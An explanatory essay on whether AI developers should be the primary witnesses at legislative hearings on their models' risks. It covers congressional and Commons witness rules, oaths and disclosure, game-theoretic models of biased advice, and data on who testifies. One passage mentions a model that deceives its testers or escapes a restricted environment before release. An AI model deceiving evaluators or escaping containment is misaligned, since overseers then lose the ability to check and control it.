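# Whether AI developers should be the main witnesses in legislative hearings on the risks of their own models

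## How legislatures choose witnesses and what rules bind them

Legislatures learn about the risks of artificial intelligence largely through hearings (usually called oral evidence sessions in Britain), in which a committee questions witnesses. When the subject is a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, committees often turn to the developer, the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it. They have good reason to, since the developer ran the internal tests, holds the records of what went wrong, and employs the people who can explain the results. Outside experts usually work from what the company has published or agreed to show them.

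An AI developer has the largest stake in the rules for its own models. It would have to meet any testing or licensing requirement, and it would bear any liability for damage its models cause. That makes the developer an interested witness, one who gains or loses by what the legislature decides. A committee cannot easily find equally knowledgeable witnesses without that stake, because the people who know a model best mostly work for the company that built it.

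Whether developers should be the main witnesses on the risks of their own models therefore depends a good deal on who chose them, who else testifies, what happens if they say something false, and what they must disclose about their finances.

### What makes a witness the primary voice

"Primary voice" is a more exact term than "main witness". It means the witness or group whose account of the facts and framing of the choices a committee mainly relies on. Nobody can directly observe members' reliance, but four signs of it appear in the public record.

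- The share of seats. How many of the witnesses work for developers, counted over the whole inquiry and not just on the day with the cameras?
- The order of speaking. An early witness sets the terms in which everyone else has to argue, and a late one can correct what came before.
- Who can answer whom. A developer's claim carries more weight if nobody with the knowledge to dispute it testifies afterwards or sits at the same table.
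- Whose account ends up in the committee's report, as fact or as the list of options worth considering.

These four measures can give different results. A developer might hold one seat in six and still supply every number in the committee's report, because no other witness had numbers. The report deserves the most weight, since seats and speaking order matter only through their effect on what the committee believes. It is also the hardest measure to apply in the United States, where many hearings end without a report. In those cases, the bill that members later draft or the letters they send must serve as a substitute.

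### Hearings to write law and hearings to find out what went wrong

The Congressional Research Service (2010), the nonpartisan research staff of the US Congress, sorts hearings into legislative, oversight, investigative and confirmation hearings, and notes that one hearing can combine several types. The useful distinction here is between hearings held to write law and hearings held to establish what went wrong.

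A committee writing law wants to know what to require of developers. A developer can mostly offer advice on this question, and it has a direct stake in the answer. The committee can instead get advice from academics, civil society groups and other companies.

A committee investigating an incident wants to know what the model did, when the company found out and whom it told. The developer's staff are fact witnesses, people who can say what happened or what they know at first hand, and few others can take their place. They also have the most to hide, so the committee needs documents and often has to compel people to come. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), subpoenas (legal orders to appear or to hand over documents) are most common at investigative hearings.

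Members ask factual questions at both kinds of hearing. A senator who wants to know how dangerous a model is may well ask at a hearing on a bill, and if the chief executive answering came by invitation and brought no documents, the committee gets its answer under the weaker rules.

### Who chooses in Congress

Witnesses have no inherent right to testify and need an invitation from the committee or subcommittee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015). In the Senate, committee staff look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter, so the majority usually has a fair idea of what a witness will say. Committees generally try to include a range of views, but they may invite only people who hold one view, which the Congressional Research Service treats as within their discretion. Some committees limit this discretion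 somewhat. The Senate Finance Committee directs its staff to aim for a balance of views early in the hearings and allows every member to choose witnesses.

The minority party's one formal right is to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. In the U.S. House of Representatives, clause 2(j)(1) of Rule XI (2025) grants this right if a majority of the committee's minority members ask the chair before the hearing ends. Paragraph 4(d) of Senate Rule XXVI has nearly the same wording but exempts the Appropriations Committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2015).

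In practice members rarely invoke either version. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* describes the House rule as a "backstop". In the vast majority of hearings, the majority agrees to invite some of the minority's preferred witnesses, and the threat of an extra day helps the minority negotiate. The right is limited because the committee alone judges whether testimony is pertinent and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), need not hear minority witnesses who stray from the announced subject. A more serious limit is that a minority witness may decline to come. The committee can then issue a subpoena but does not have to, according to an earlier edition of the paper (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The minority can therefore bring in a willing critic of a developer fairly easily, but it needs votes from the other side to compel an unwilling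 developer to appear. House Democrats tried to force testimony in 2026 and failed.

The committee also decides the order and format of testimony. By custom, members of Congress testify first, and senior officials often get a similar privilege. The committee can order the other witnesses so that one can respond to another's arguments. Many committees use panels, in which all the witnesses make their statements and members can then question any of them. When a panel includes a developer and an informed critic, members can easily test a claim by asking the critic whether it is true, but they have to think to ask.

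House rules give each member five minutes with each witness. A chief executive can describe a testing programme in general terms in that time, but a member can hardly pursue one bad result through several evasive answers. The rules also let a committee vote to allow extended questioning by chosen members or by its staff, for up to an hour in total, divided equally between the parties. For a technical subject, questioning by prepared staff looks like the most useful of these options.

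House hearings are open to the public unless the committee votes to close them, which it can do only if an open hearing would endanger national security, compromise sensitive law enforcement information, violate a law or House rule, or include testimony that may defame, degrade or incriminate someone. Commercial secrecy is not a ground in itself. A developer that wants to discuss the weaknesses of an unreleased model in private has to rely on one of those grounds or talk to members outside a formal hearing.

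### Subpoenas, oaths and false statements

Most people accept an invitation to testify because they see it as a chance to publicize their views, and developers have the same incentive. When someone refuses, Rule XXVI of the U.S. *Standing Rules of the Senate* lets every standing committee and subcommittee compel them to attend and produce documents. On some committees the chair and the senior minority member authorize a subpoena together, on others the committee has to vote, and a few let the chair act alone in limited circumstances.

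A House committee can authorize a subpoena by vote, with a majority of its members present, or delegate that power to its chair. It can subpoena any person or entity within the United States, public or private, but presumably not a foreign developer with no American presence. Only the full House can authorize enforcement of the subpoena. A witness who still refuses to comply risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, but months may have passed by then.

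The chair of a House committee, or a member the chair designates, may put witnesses under oath but is not required to. Sworn witnesses are subject to the federal perjury statute (18 U.S.C. § 1621), which makes it a crime for them to make a material statement that they do not believe to be true.

Unsworn witnesses can also be prosecuted for lying. Section 1001 of the same title makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, or to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Either offence can bring up to five years in prison. In Congress, however, apart from administrative matters such as payroll claims, section 1001 applies only to an "investigation or review" that a committee or other congressional body conducts under its authority and in line with the rules of its chamber. That wording fits an inquiry into an incident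 better than a hearing on a bill, so putting witnesses under oath is most useful when the committee's purpose is to legislate.

Under either statute, prosecutors must prove that a witness made a false statement of fact and knew it was false. A chief executive who sincerely predicts that the next model will be safe has therefore committed no crime if the prediction turns out wrong, and neither has one who answers accurately but volunteers nothing further. The law gives a committee some protection when it asks whether a test took place, but almost none when it asks how worried it should be, which is the kind of question that matters most in hearings on AI risk.

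### What a witness before the House must disclose

The U.S. House's disclosure rule for witnesses, known as Truth in Testimony, dates from 1997, according to the historical notes in *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. The House added payments from foreign governments to the required disclosures in 2015. In 2021 it added positions of trust in interested organizations and set the period for past payments at 36 months.

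The current text is clause 2(g)(5) of Rule XI. It applies to anyone who appears in a non-governmental capacity, and that person's written statement has to include:

(i) a curriculum vitae;

(ii) any federal grants or contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments "originating with a foreign government", that the witness or an entity the witness represents received in the past 36 months and that relate to the subject of the hearing, with the amount of each and its source or country of origin;

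Disclosure rules can require a witness to state whether they are a fiduciary, which includes "a director, officer, advisor, or resident agent", of any organization with an interest in the subject.

The committee must post the statement online 24 hours before the testimony where practicable, and no later than a day after it. The table shows how the text applies to interests that a witness on AI might have.

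| Interest | Must the witness disclose it? |
|---|---|
| The developer's federal contracts on the subject of the hearing | Yes, with amount and source, if the witness represents the developer |
| A foreign government's contract with the developer on that subject | Yes, with amount and country, if the witness represents the developer |
| An investment in the developer by a foreign state's fund | Unclear: the clause covers payments but does not define them |
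| A post as director, officer or adviser of a developer | Yes, but not the pay or the size of any shareholding |
| Salary from a developer, for an employee who is not a fiduciary | No |
| Shares or options in a developer | No |
| A developer's grant to the witness's university or think tank | No |
| What the developer spends on lobbying or political donations | No |

The rule mainly covers government money. Most conflicts of interest in AI would involve private money, which the rule covers only through the question about fiduciaries. Witnesses answer that question with a yes or no and perhaps a name.

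A professor must disclose a seat on a developer's advisory board, but not grants from that developer to the professor's laboratory. A professor whose laboratory depends on such grants may therefore testify as the disinterested expert who balances the company. This gap does little harm when the witness is a chief executive, because everyone knows whom he or she works for. It does more harm when the witness looks independent. An independent witness has no financial or contractual tie to the company under discussion, though independence is a matter of degree. Proposals for fuller disclosure respond to gaps like this.

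Enforcement is also weak. In *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog group, reviewed how think tanks comply and described a loophole in the self-reporting. Witnesses decide which payments are "related to the subject matter of the hearing", and each committee is responsible for checking. POGO reviewed the pre-2021 text, but those words are still in the rule. Only a member of the committee can object on the House floor that a hearing broke the rule, and only after making a timely objection in committee.

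Individual committees can require witnesses to disclose more than the House rules do. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) gives two examples. The Natural Resources Committee requires non-governmental witnesses to disclose litigation involving the federal government, and the Foreign Affairs Committee asks about foreign government contracts and payments still under negotiation. Neither requirement covers private funding.

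The Senate's standing rules have no counterpart to the House's Truth in Testimony rule. They call for written testimony at least a day ahead, again with an exception for Appropriations, and let each committee decide whether to ask witnesses about their funding.

### Select committees in the House of Commons

A Commons select committee is a cross-party group of MPs with a chair elected by other MPs. The committees that monitor government departments examine their spending, administration and policy. They can also consider draft legislation, so a single inquiry may both investigate a failure and advise on a bill.

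According to the House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022), a committee first publishes a call for evidence, to which anyone may respond in writing. It then often picks its oral witnesses from those who responded, or looks for others to fill gaps. A developer's critics can therefore put their views on the record even if they are never called to testify. At the end, the committee usually publishes a report with references to the evidence it used, so readers can see whose evidence it relied on most. It expects a government response within two months.

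When a committee invites an organization, it usually lets the organization choose who will represent it. This custom favours developers, because a company can send its head of public policy to answer questions about tests that somebody else ran. The committee may instead ask for a named person or the holder of a particular post, and it probably should for questions of fact.

Oral sessions usually begin with questions rather than the opening statements that witnesses make in Congress. Committee staff informally tell witnesses the likely topics beforehand. They may also ask witnesses on a later panel to arrive early to hear the earlier evidence and comment on it. A committee can therefore give independent experts the chance to correct the developer simply by scheduling them after it. In its guide for MPs, the House of Commons describes the purpose of questioning as drawing out evidence and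 discourages members from using the time for speeches.

Almost all select committees can send for "persons, papers and records", require witnesses to answer, and take evidence on oath, which exposes a witness to the law of perjury. The guidance describes all of these powers as rarely used. The *Osmotherly Rules* (2014), the government's instructions to civil servants who appear before committees, cover cases where a minister does not want to send an official. The committee could order the official to attend and ask the House to enforce the order, but this would be "a very exceptional action".

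The House of Commons has little power to enforce a summons, so a developer that refuses to appear before one of its committees risks little beyond bad publicity. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, refused to appear before a committee investigating disinformation, even after the House issued an order backing the committee. The following year the House found him in contempt and admonished him, but imposed no other penalty. Within four months he was a senior adviser to the Prime Minister.

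Witnesses who do attend speak under parliamentary privilege, so nobody can use their formal evidence as the basis of civil or criminal proceedings against them or anyone else. This is valuable protection for a former employee who wants to describe what happened inside a company, although it does not cover a submission that the witness publishes before the committee does. Privilege also protects the company. Knowingly misleading a committee is a contempt of the House, which the Committee of Privileges can investigate, but witnesses rarely take an oath, so a false statement will seldom be a criminal offence. An executive who lied to a UK committee would most likely face only a report by MPs, while one who told the same lie to a congressional investigation could go to prison, even without having sworn an oath.

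Under the Commons guidance, witnesses are not asked to declare their interests. Committee staff ask for a witness's name and job title, any expenses claim, and any matter before the courts, but not who funds the witness's research or whether the witness owns shares in the company under discussion. MPs must declare their interests under the House of Commons' *The Code of Conduct together with the Guide to the Rules*, so a committee member who holds shares in a developer has to disclose them. An expert witness with the same shares does not have to mention them unless someone on the committee asks.

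## What legislators can learn from a witness with a stake in the outcome

A committee that knows a witness has a stake must still decide how much of the testimony to believe. A developer's chief executive has an obvious conflict of interest, since a stake in the outcome could distort the testimony, but may also know things that nobody else in the room knows. Economists have studied advice from interested parties since the early 1980s, and their results support parts of the case for making developers the main witnesses and parts of the case against it.

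### The case for giving developers the main role

The main argument for relying on developers is that they have private knowledge of test results and incidents. This knowledge matters most before release, when outsiders can study a model only if the company lets them. If a model deceives its testers or escapes a restricted environment at that stage, the public may never hear about it. Academics can explain how such failures happen in general, but they usually don't know whether one has happened recently.

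Developers can also make commitments. A professor can recommend that a company delay a release or let government testers in, but the company's chief executive can agree to do it during the hearing, and members can press for a date.

Hearings also hold executives accountable in person. A chief executive who has to answer questions in public has to find out the answers first, and may hear bad news from the engineers in the process. The answers go on the record under the executive's name, so journalists, courts and later committees can compare them with what happened.

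These arguments are strong reasons to call developers as witnesses but weaker reasons to make them the main witnesses, because the arguments mostly concern facts and promises. A developer may know how often a model helped a tester with a dangerous task, but it has no special knowledge of how much danger the public should accept.

### The case against

The simplest objection to relying on developers' testimony is that they can disclose results selectively. A developer may run hundreds of tests and describe only the ten that went well. This testimony can mislead even if every sentence is true, and members who have never seen the full list of tests don't know what to ask about.

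A witness's control of the framing can be hard to notice. A committee has limited time, so a witness who supplies good evidence on one risk can draw attention away from another. Cotton and Dellis (2015), in *Informational lobbying and agenda distortion*, argue that lobbying can distort the agenda even when lobbyists give no money and neither distort nor withhold evidence. If they are right, a developer could tell the whole truth about criminals misusing its models and still leave the committee with little time for the company's own security failures.

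The last objection is that developers may favour rules that burden their rivals. A licence costing $20 million per model would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales and 40% from one with $50 million. A large developer could sincerely support the licence on safety grounds and also gain from it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees this as a standard case of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies steer their regulator or legislature towards their own benefit. The gains from a badly designed rule go to a few organized companies while the costs are spread across everyone else, so the companies have more reason to turn up and argue.

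Dickinson, a law professor, draws a more radical conclusion from this than most critics of developers would. He thinks legislatures can't gather the detailed and fast-changing information that good technology rules require, and that they should mostly leave new technology to general law on matters such as fraud and injury. If he is right, replacing one set of witnesses with another would achieve little. His argument has less force when a committee is investigating an incident, because the committee can establish what happened without writing a rule. A rule that benefits an incumbent can also still be a good one, since a licence might burden small companies and yet prevent serious harm.

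### How much a biased adviser can convey

Both cases leave open how much a committee can learn from someone whose aims differ from its own. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic answer for an adviser who knows something that a decision maker doesn't. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and nobody can verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. The decision maker, who knows the adviser's bias, then acts on the message.

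In an example with invented numbers, the strictness a model warrants is a number *w* between 0 (no restrictions) and 1 (a ban on release), with every value equally likely beforehand. The developer knows *w* and the legislator doesn't. The legislator wants the rule to equal *w*, while the developer wants it 0.1 lower. Each measures the harm from a rule as the square of its distance from the rule they want.

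Without advice, the legislator's best choice is 0.5. For a number spread evenly over a range of length *L*, the average squared error from choosing the midpoint is *L*²/12, so here it is 1/12, or about 0.083.

No exact figure that the developer reports for *w* is credible. If the legislator believed the report, a developer whose model warranted 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the rule it wanted. The legislator would expect this and add 0.1 back, so the developer would have to report 0.4 to get that rule, and so on.

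A cruder message can be. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", with a boundary at some value *t*:

1. After "low", the legislator knows that *w* lies between 0 and *t*, and chooses the midpoint, *t*/2. After "high", the legislator chooses (*t* + 1)/2.
2. A developer whose model warrants exactly *t* must find the two rules equally good. Otherwise developers close to the boundary would switch to the other message.
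3. That developer wants *t* − 0.1, which therefore has to lie halfway between the two rules. The halfway point is *t*/2 + 0.25.
4. Setting *t* − 0.1 equal to *t*/2 + 0.25 gives *t* = 0.7. The legislator chooses 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high".

The developer now has no reason to lie. If its model warrants a rule of 0.75, the developer would prefer 0.65. It says "high" because the resulting rule of 0.85 is closer to that than the alternative of 0.35, which it would find too lax.

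The "low" range has length 0.7 and an average squared error of 0.49/12, or 0.041. The "high" range has length 0.3 and an average squared error of 0.09/12, or 0.0075. Weighted by how often the developer sends each message, the average error is 0.7 × 0.041 + 0.3 × 0.0075, or about 0.031. Listening to a biased developer therefore removes more than half of the error the legislator would make alone.

A third message, such as "medium", wouldn't be credible with this bias. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the general condition for an adviser who wants more than the truth warrants. Reversed for a developer who wants less, the condition requires each range to be 0.4 (four times the bias) shorter than the one below it. Three ranges that add up to 1 would then have lengths of 0.73, 0.33 and −0.07, which is impossible because a length can't be negative.

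When the developer has two messages, "low" and "high", the boundary between them on a risk scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5 plus twice the developer's bias. At a bias of 0.25 the boundary reaches 1, so the "high" range disappears and the developer conveys no information.

| How much laxer the developer wants the rule | Distinct messages it can credibly send | Legislator's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
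| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so no information | 0.083 |

The pattern holds well beyond these numbers. In a *Corrigendum* to Crawford and Sobel's 1982 paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof of the general theorem but confirmed the theorem itself.

### Warnings, reassurances and rankings

In the example, a warning is much more informative than a reassurance. "High" narrows *w* to a range 0.3 wide, while "low" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide. If a model warrants a rule of 0.69, its developer says "low" and the model gets a rule of 0.35, about half of what it warrants. This is why evidence against interest, meaning testimony that damages the witness who gives it, gets extra weight. A developer that wants lax rules has little reason to invent a danger, so a committee can largely believe a developer that admits one. A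 developer's statement that a model is safe should change members' minds much less.

Informative testimony also depends on what each side expects of the other. Wolitzky notes that every such situation has another stable outcome, in which the adviser's words carry no information and the decision maker ignores them. If members assume that everything a developer says is public relations, the developer gains nothing by being careful about when it calls a risk "high", and members can lose the limited information its testimony could have given them.

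Some developers may oppose a rule whatever the facts are. If the only question is whether to adopt it, their unverifiable claims tell legislators nothing. But these developers may still be able to rank risks truthfully. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The seller can credibly say which is better, because it gains equally from both sales, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A committee might likewise learn more by asking a developer which of two risks worries it most than by asking whether either needs regulation. Wolitzky doubts how robust the result is. If rules on one risk would cost the developer slightly more, that difference may determine which risk it names.

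Awkwardly for critics of developers, the legislator in the example would do better to let the developer set the rule than to ask for its advice. The rule would be too lax by at most 0.1, for a squared error of no more than 0.01, compared with 0.031 from listening. It would use all of the developer's information, with a small known bias. This is roughly the theoretical case for self-regulation. It depends on the bias being small, since at a bias of about a third of the scale the legislator would do better by choosing 0.5 without any advice. A developer that is racing competitors to release a model, and would bear only part of any damage, could easily be that far from what the public wants.

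### Facts that a committee can check

A developer can back up much of what it knows with test reports, logs and emails, which it can withhold but can't easily fake. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), one of the papers that started the study of this situation, reaches a far more hopeful conclusion than the work on cheap talk, where claims can't be verified.

Suppose everyone knows that the developer has run a test showing how strict a rule its model warrants, from 0 (least strict) to 1 (strictest). The developer always prefers a less strict rule. If the committee assumed that an unpublished result was average and set the rule at 0.5, every developer with a result below 0.5 would publish it. The unpublished results would then average 0.75, so the committee would raise the rule for silent developers to 0.75. Developers with results between 0.5 and 0.75 would then publish, raising the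 average among the rest to 0.875, and so on. In the end, only a developer with the worst possible result would have nothing to gain from publishing. The committee can therefore get developers to disclose their results by assuming that any unpublished result is the worst possible.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows when testimony from an interested witness is enough. A decision maker who thinks strategically, and who knows both the relevant variables and what the witness wants, may not need a rival witness. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, competing witnesses generally don't make up for that, though they can when their interests are sufficiently opposed.

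For AI, the weak point is the committee's knowledge of the relevant variables. A committee can't draw conclusions from a missing test result if it doesn't know whether the test took place. Suppose there is a three-in-four chance that the developer ran the test, and that risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with higher scores worse. The committee should then assign a silent developer's model a score of 2/3. A quarter of developers have no result, and their models average 0.5. Another quarter (a third of the three quarters who ran the test) hide scores above 2/3, which average 5/6. The two groups are the same size, so the average among silent developers is 2/3, and only developers with lower scores will publish.

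The worst third of the tested models stay hidden among the untested ones. Scepticism towards developers who report no result still helps, but it also punishes those who honestly have none, and it doesn't expose the worst models. Even with a 99% chance that the test took place, roughly the worst 9% of tested models would stay hidden.

Members should ask which tests the developer ran before they ask how the model did. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart of the projected lifetime costs of one furnace model. The buyer can check that chart but doesn't know which other charts the salesman chose not to show. A committee is in much the same position when a developer presents a favourable safety score.

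### What a second adviser adds

Legislators can call a second witness to offset the first one's bias, but whether this helps depends on what the second witness wants. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends the cheap talk model to a decision maker who hears two informed experts in turn. In this model, consulting both experts is always beneficial if they are biased in opposite directions, but never if they are biased in the same direction.

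Suppose a developer understates a risk and the next witness is a second developer that also wants lax rules. The second developer could correct the record, but that would help bring about a stricter rule that it doesn't want. A critic who knows the facts and wants stricter rules has a strong reason to correct the record, and the first developer has to take that into account before it testifies. Three chief executives from rival developers may therefore tell legislators little more than one would about how strict the rules should be.

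Rival AI developers disagree about some things. For example, a company that keeps its models private and one that publishes them for anyone to download will have opposed interests in a rule on publication. On that question, they may check each other quite well, and each might be a useful witness on the other's failures.

In Krishna and Morgan's analysis, one round of testimony doesn't bring out everything the witnesses know, even when their biases are opposed, but an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal may. This favours letting the critic respond to the developer and the developer answer back. A panel allows that exchange, while five-minute turns discourage it.

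In theory, a committee can get the truth from two informed advisers by questioning them separately and, if their answers differ, choosing a rule that both would hate. Each adviser then does best by telling the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky presents a version of this and says its assumptions aren't necessarily realistic. A committee that banned a model because two engineers remembered a test differently would be punishing ordinary human error. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) also finds that such results can be fragile. With moderate conflict between the advisers and the listener, even a tiny probability of what the paper calls disagreement states can make communication collapse, and a listener may fail to learn the full truth no matter how many advisers there are.

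The greater difficulty in applying these theories to AI hearings is that they assume a second adviser who knows the facts. An outside critic who has read only the company's published report can say that it is incomplete but not what is missing. By this reasoning, a former employee or a government tester with access to the model is more useful to legislators than several well-informed outsiders.

Adding witnesses can also change how much each one reveals. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that, under some conditions, the effect depends on whether concealment or disclosure harms the witness. If hiding or falsifying information is harmful, more openness from one witness encourages more from the others. But if disclosure is harmful, each witness tends to leave it to the rest, and the committee can end up worse off with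 more witnesses. Witnesses at these hearings can face both kinds of harm, because subpoenas and the threat of prosecution make concealment risky, while trade secrets and possible lawsuits make disclosure risky. When a committee relies on voluntary testimony, witnesses mainly face the risks of disclosure.

### Why paid advocates may find more than a neutral expert

The advisers discussed so far already knew the facts. Often somebody has to find them, and that costs money. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain why two partisans may do this better than one neutral expert paid to look at both sides.

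In a simplified version of their argument, a search for evidence in favour of tighter rules succeeds with probability 0.4, and so does a search for evidence in favour of looser rules. Each search costs 1. The legislature leaves the law alone if both searches fail, or if both succeed and the findings cancel out. The investigators' pay can depend only on what the legislature decides.

A neutral investigator who gets a fee only if the law changes has a 0.4 chance of earning it after one search. After two searches the chance is 0.48, the probability that exactly one of them succeeds. The second search adds only 0.08 because it often turns up evidence that cancels the first. If a search costs the investigator 1, the fee must be 1/0.08, or 12.5, to make the second search worthwhile, and the legislature's expected cost is 0.48 × 12.5, or 6. If each search had at least a 0.5 chance of success, the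 second would add nothing, and no fee would make it worthwhile.

The legislature could instead hire one advocate for each side and pay each only if the law moves in that advocate's favor. An advocate who searches wins with probability 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and one who doesn't search never wins. A fee of about 4.2 is enough to make searching worthwhile, so each advocate costs 1 on average. Together they cost 2, a third of the earlier price for the same two searches.

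The advantage doesn't depend entirely on the odd rule about pay. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, lets contracts reward both the decision and the information an agent supplies, and still finds partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. But real neutral experts may work hard out of professional pride, which these theories leave out.

This is the best theoretical defence of letting developers argue their own side in a hearing, but it only works if someone equally motivated searches for evidence on the other side. Developers pay for their own lawyers, lobbyists and researchers, and their critics usually have much less money. If only the developer searched in the example, the committee would see the evidence for looser rules 40% of the time and would never see the evidence for tighter rules.

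### When nobody knows which way the witness leans

It isn't clear whether AI developers are inclined to understate or overstate risks, although most of this reasoning assumes that the committee knows. Some critics accuse developers of hiding risks to avoid regulation, while others accuse them of exaggerating risks to make their products sound powerful, attract investment or justify rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Several developers have asked for binding rules, which members can take as an admission against the developers' own interests or as a bid for protection from competitors.

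The earlier example can include this doubt. Suppose the developer is equally likely to want a rule 0.1 laxer than warranted or 0.1 stricter, and the legislator can't tell which. Because the two biases are symmetric, the legislator's rules after "low" and "high" are equally far from 0.5, so a developer says "high" whenever it wants a rule above 0.5. A developer that wants laxer rules says "high" when *w* is above 0.6, and one that wants stricter rules says it when *w* is above 0.4. The average *w* when the developer says "high" is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.74. The legislator chooses 0.74 after "high" and 0.26 after "low", with an average squared error of about 0.026.

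That is a little better than the 0.031 when the bias is known, because the boundaries of 0.6 and 0.4 are nearer the middle than 0.7, so the two messages divide the possibilities more evenly. Uncertainty about a witness's motives doesn't by itself make the testimony worthless.

A warning loses its special value. The error after "high" was 0.0075 when the developer was known to lean towards lax rules, and it is now 0.026, the same as after "low". A committee can't treat a developer's warning as evidence against interest unless it has independent reason to think that the warning hurts the developer. If the legislator in the example wrongly assumes this and the developer wants strict rules, the legislator will choose rules that are 0.1 too strict on average.

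The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the legislator has the odds right and that the two biases are the same size. A biased witness may also try to hide the bias. Thordal-Le Quement analyses a listener who pays to consult experts one after another. Each expert is either unbiased or wants to push the decision as high as possible, and the listener can't tell which. Biased experts have a reason to imitate unbiased ones so that the listener stops consulting others. As a result, the listener can be worse off when more experts are available, or when experts are more trustworthy on the whole.

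Experts who depend on the developer for information raise a related problem. *Peddling Influence through Well Informed Intermediaries* (Li, 2007) studies intermediaries such as critics and physicians, who may be objective or may have an agenda while wanting to look objective. A biased intermediary uses the original source's information selectively. An academic who testifies about a model based on a private briefing from its developer could be such an intermediary, and the committee would have to guess at the motives of both the academic and the developer.

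Members can better judge how a developer's interests affect its testimony by asking about one decision at a time. A developer may want strict licensing for the whole industry but a lenient reading of its own latest incident. Its warnings about AI in general therefore deserve some suspicion, but an admission about its own model is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest. Members can also compare what the company tells investors and customers with what it tells the committee, since it has reason to exaggerate different things to each audience.

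### What changes under oath

A sworn hearing breaks several assumptions of the cheap-talk example, most obviously that false statements carry no penalty. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models cases between cheap talk and the disclosure theories, in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Testimony under oath is only partly such a case, because the law punishes false statements of fact but rarely punishes forecasts. Within a single hearing, answers to questions of fact therefore come closer to the hopeful theory of disclosure, while answers about how worried the public should be remain cheap talk.

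Legislators can also make it harder for a developer to withhold information. When disclosure is voluntary, the developer decides what to show, but a committee with a subpoena can demand the list of tests and then the results. Follow-up questions also let the committee press for what the developer left out, although a witness who came by invitation can often promise a written answer later and then send very little.

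Developers also expect to testify again, and a later leak or accident can expose misleading testimony. *A Theory of Advocates* describes a planner who relies on a biased advocate for a series of decisions and learns over time how accurate the advice was, which reduces the advocate's temptation to distort it. This effect depends on somebody going back to check. Committees change their members and subjects, and a prediction about a model may be hard to check once the company has replaced it.

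Some of the example's assumptions fail in ways that make matters worse. The example assumes the developer knows *w* exactly, but developers are often unsure what their own models can do, and legislators can't hear the difference between a sincere mistake and a true statement. How strictly a model should be regulated also depends on how the public weighs safety against jobs, medicine or national power, which no test measures. And the legislator in the example wants only to get the rule right, while a real member may also want a clip for the evening news, a donation or a win for the party. Such members may not ask the questions these theories recommend, even when the witness is under oath and would have to answer.

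## What studies of witnesses and their evidence have found

Economic theory can show when a biased witness has reason to tell the truth, but not how often legislators hear from such witnesses or what they learn from them. Political scientists have tried to find out by counting witnesses and analysing transcripts, mostly from hearings on subjects other than AI. Their evidence is strongest on whom committees invite and much weaker on how useful the testimony is.

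### Who testifies in Congress and the Commons

Ban, Park and You (2022), in *How Are Politicians Informed*, compiled records of 74,082 congressional committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by affiliation, which is a crude guide to what someone will say but is public. They had no reliable way to establish the political views of so many people.

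In *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament*, Geddes (2018) counted 3,225 witnesses at 1,238 hearings of 24 Commons select committees in the 2013–14 session. He also spent 14 weeks in the Commons office that runs the committees and drew on 43 interviews with members, chairs and staff.

| Type of witness | Congress, 1960–2018 | Commons committees, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| National government (including ministers in Britain) | 25.0% | 35.2% |
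| Companies | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Universities and think tanks | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| Charities and campaign groups | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| Trade unions | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Members of the public | 2.8% | 0.4% |

The categories don't match exactly, but the two legislatures look fairly similar. Companies and trade associations together supplied about 15% of witnesses in Congress and 17% in the Commons, so business was far from being the main source of witnesses in either. But these averages cover every subject from farming to veterans' pensions, so they are a poor guide to an inquiry into a single industry. Ban and colleagues found that business witnesses were more prominent before some committees, including those on banking and on energy and commerce.

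Multinationals supplied 46% of the company witnesses who gave evidence to the Commons, and small and medium-sized firms 19%. Geddes gives several reasons for committees' choices that help explain such patterns. Committees often plan sessions at short notice, so they turn to people who are already in London and known in policy circles. They want sessions to run smoothly, which favours witnesses who are comfortable in front of MPs. They also care a good deal about political balance. Sometimes they have no choice, because the inquiry concerns a particular minister or company.

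An investigation into one developer's model falls under the last of these reasons. The others suggest that a large developer with a policy team in London would often be invited even when the committee had alternatives. Skill at presenting also matters. PSA Parliaments' *What does evidence mean to MPs and officials* (2020) describes hearings as often seen as a "theatrical performance" in which witnesses have to make their evidence accessible to politicians.

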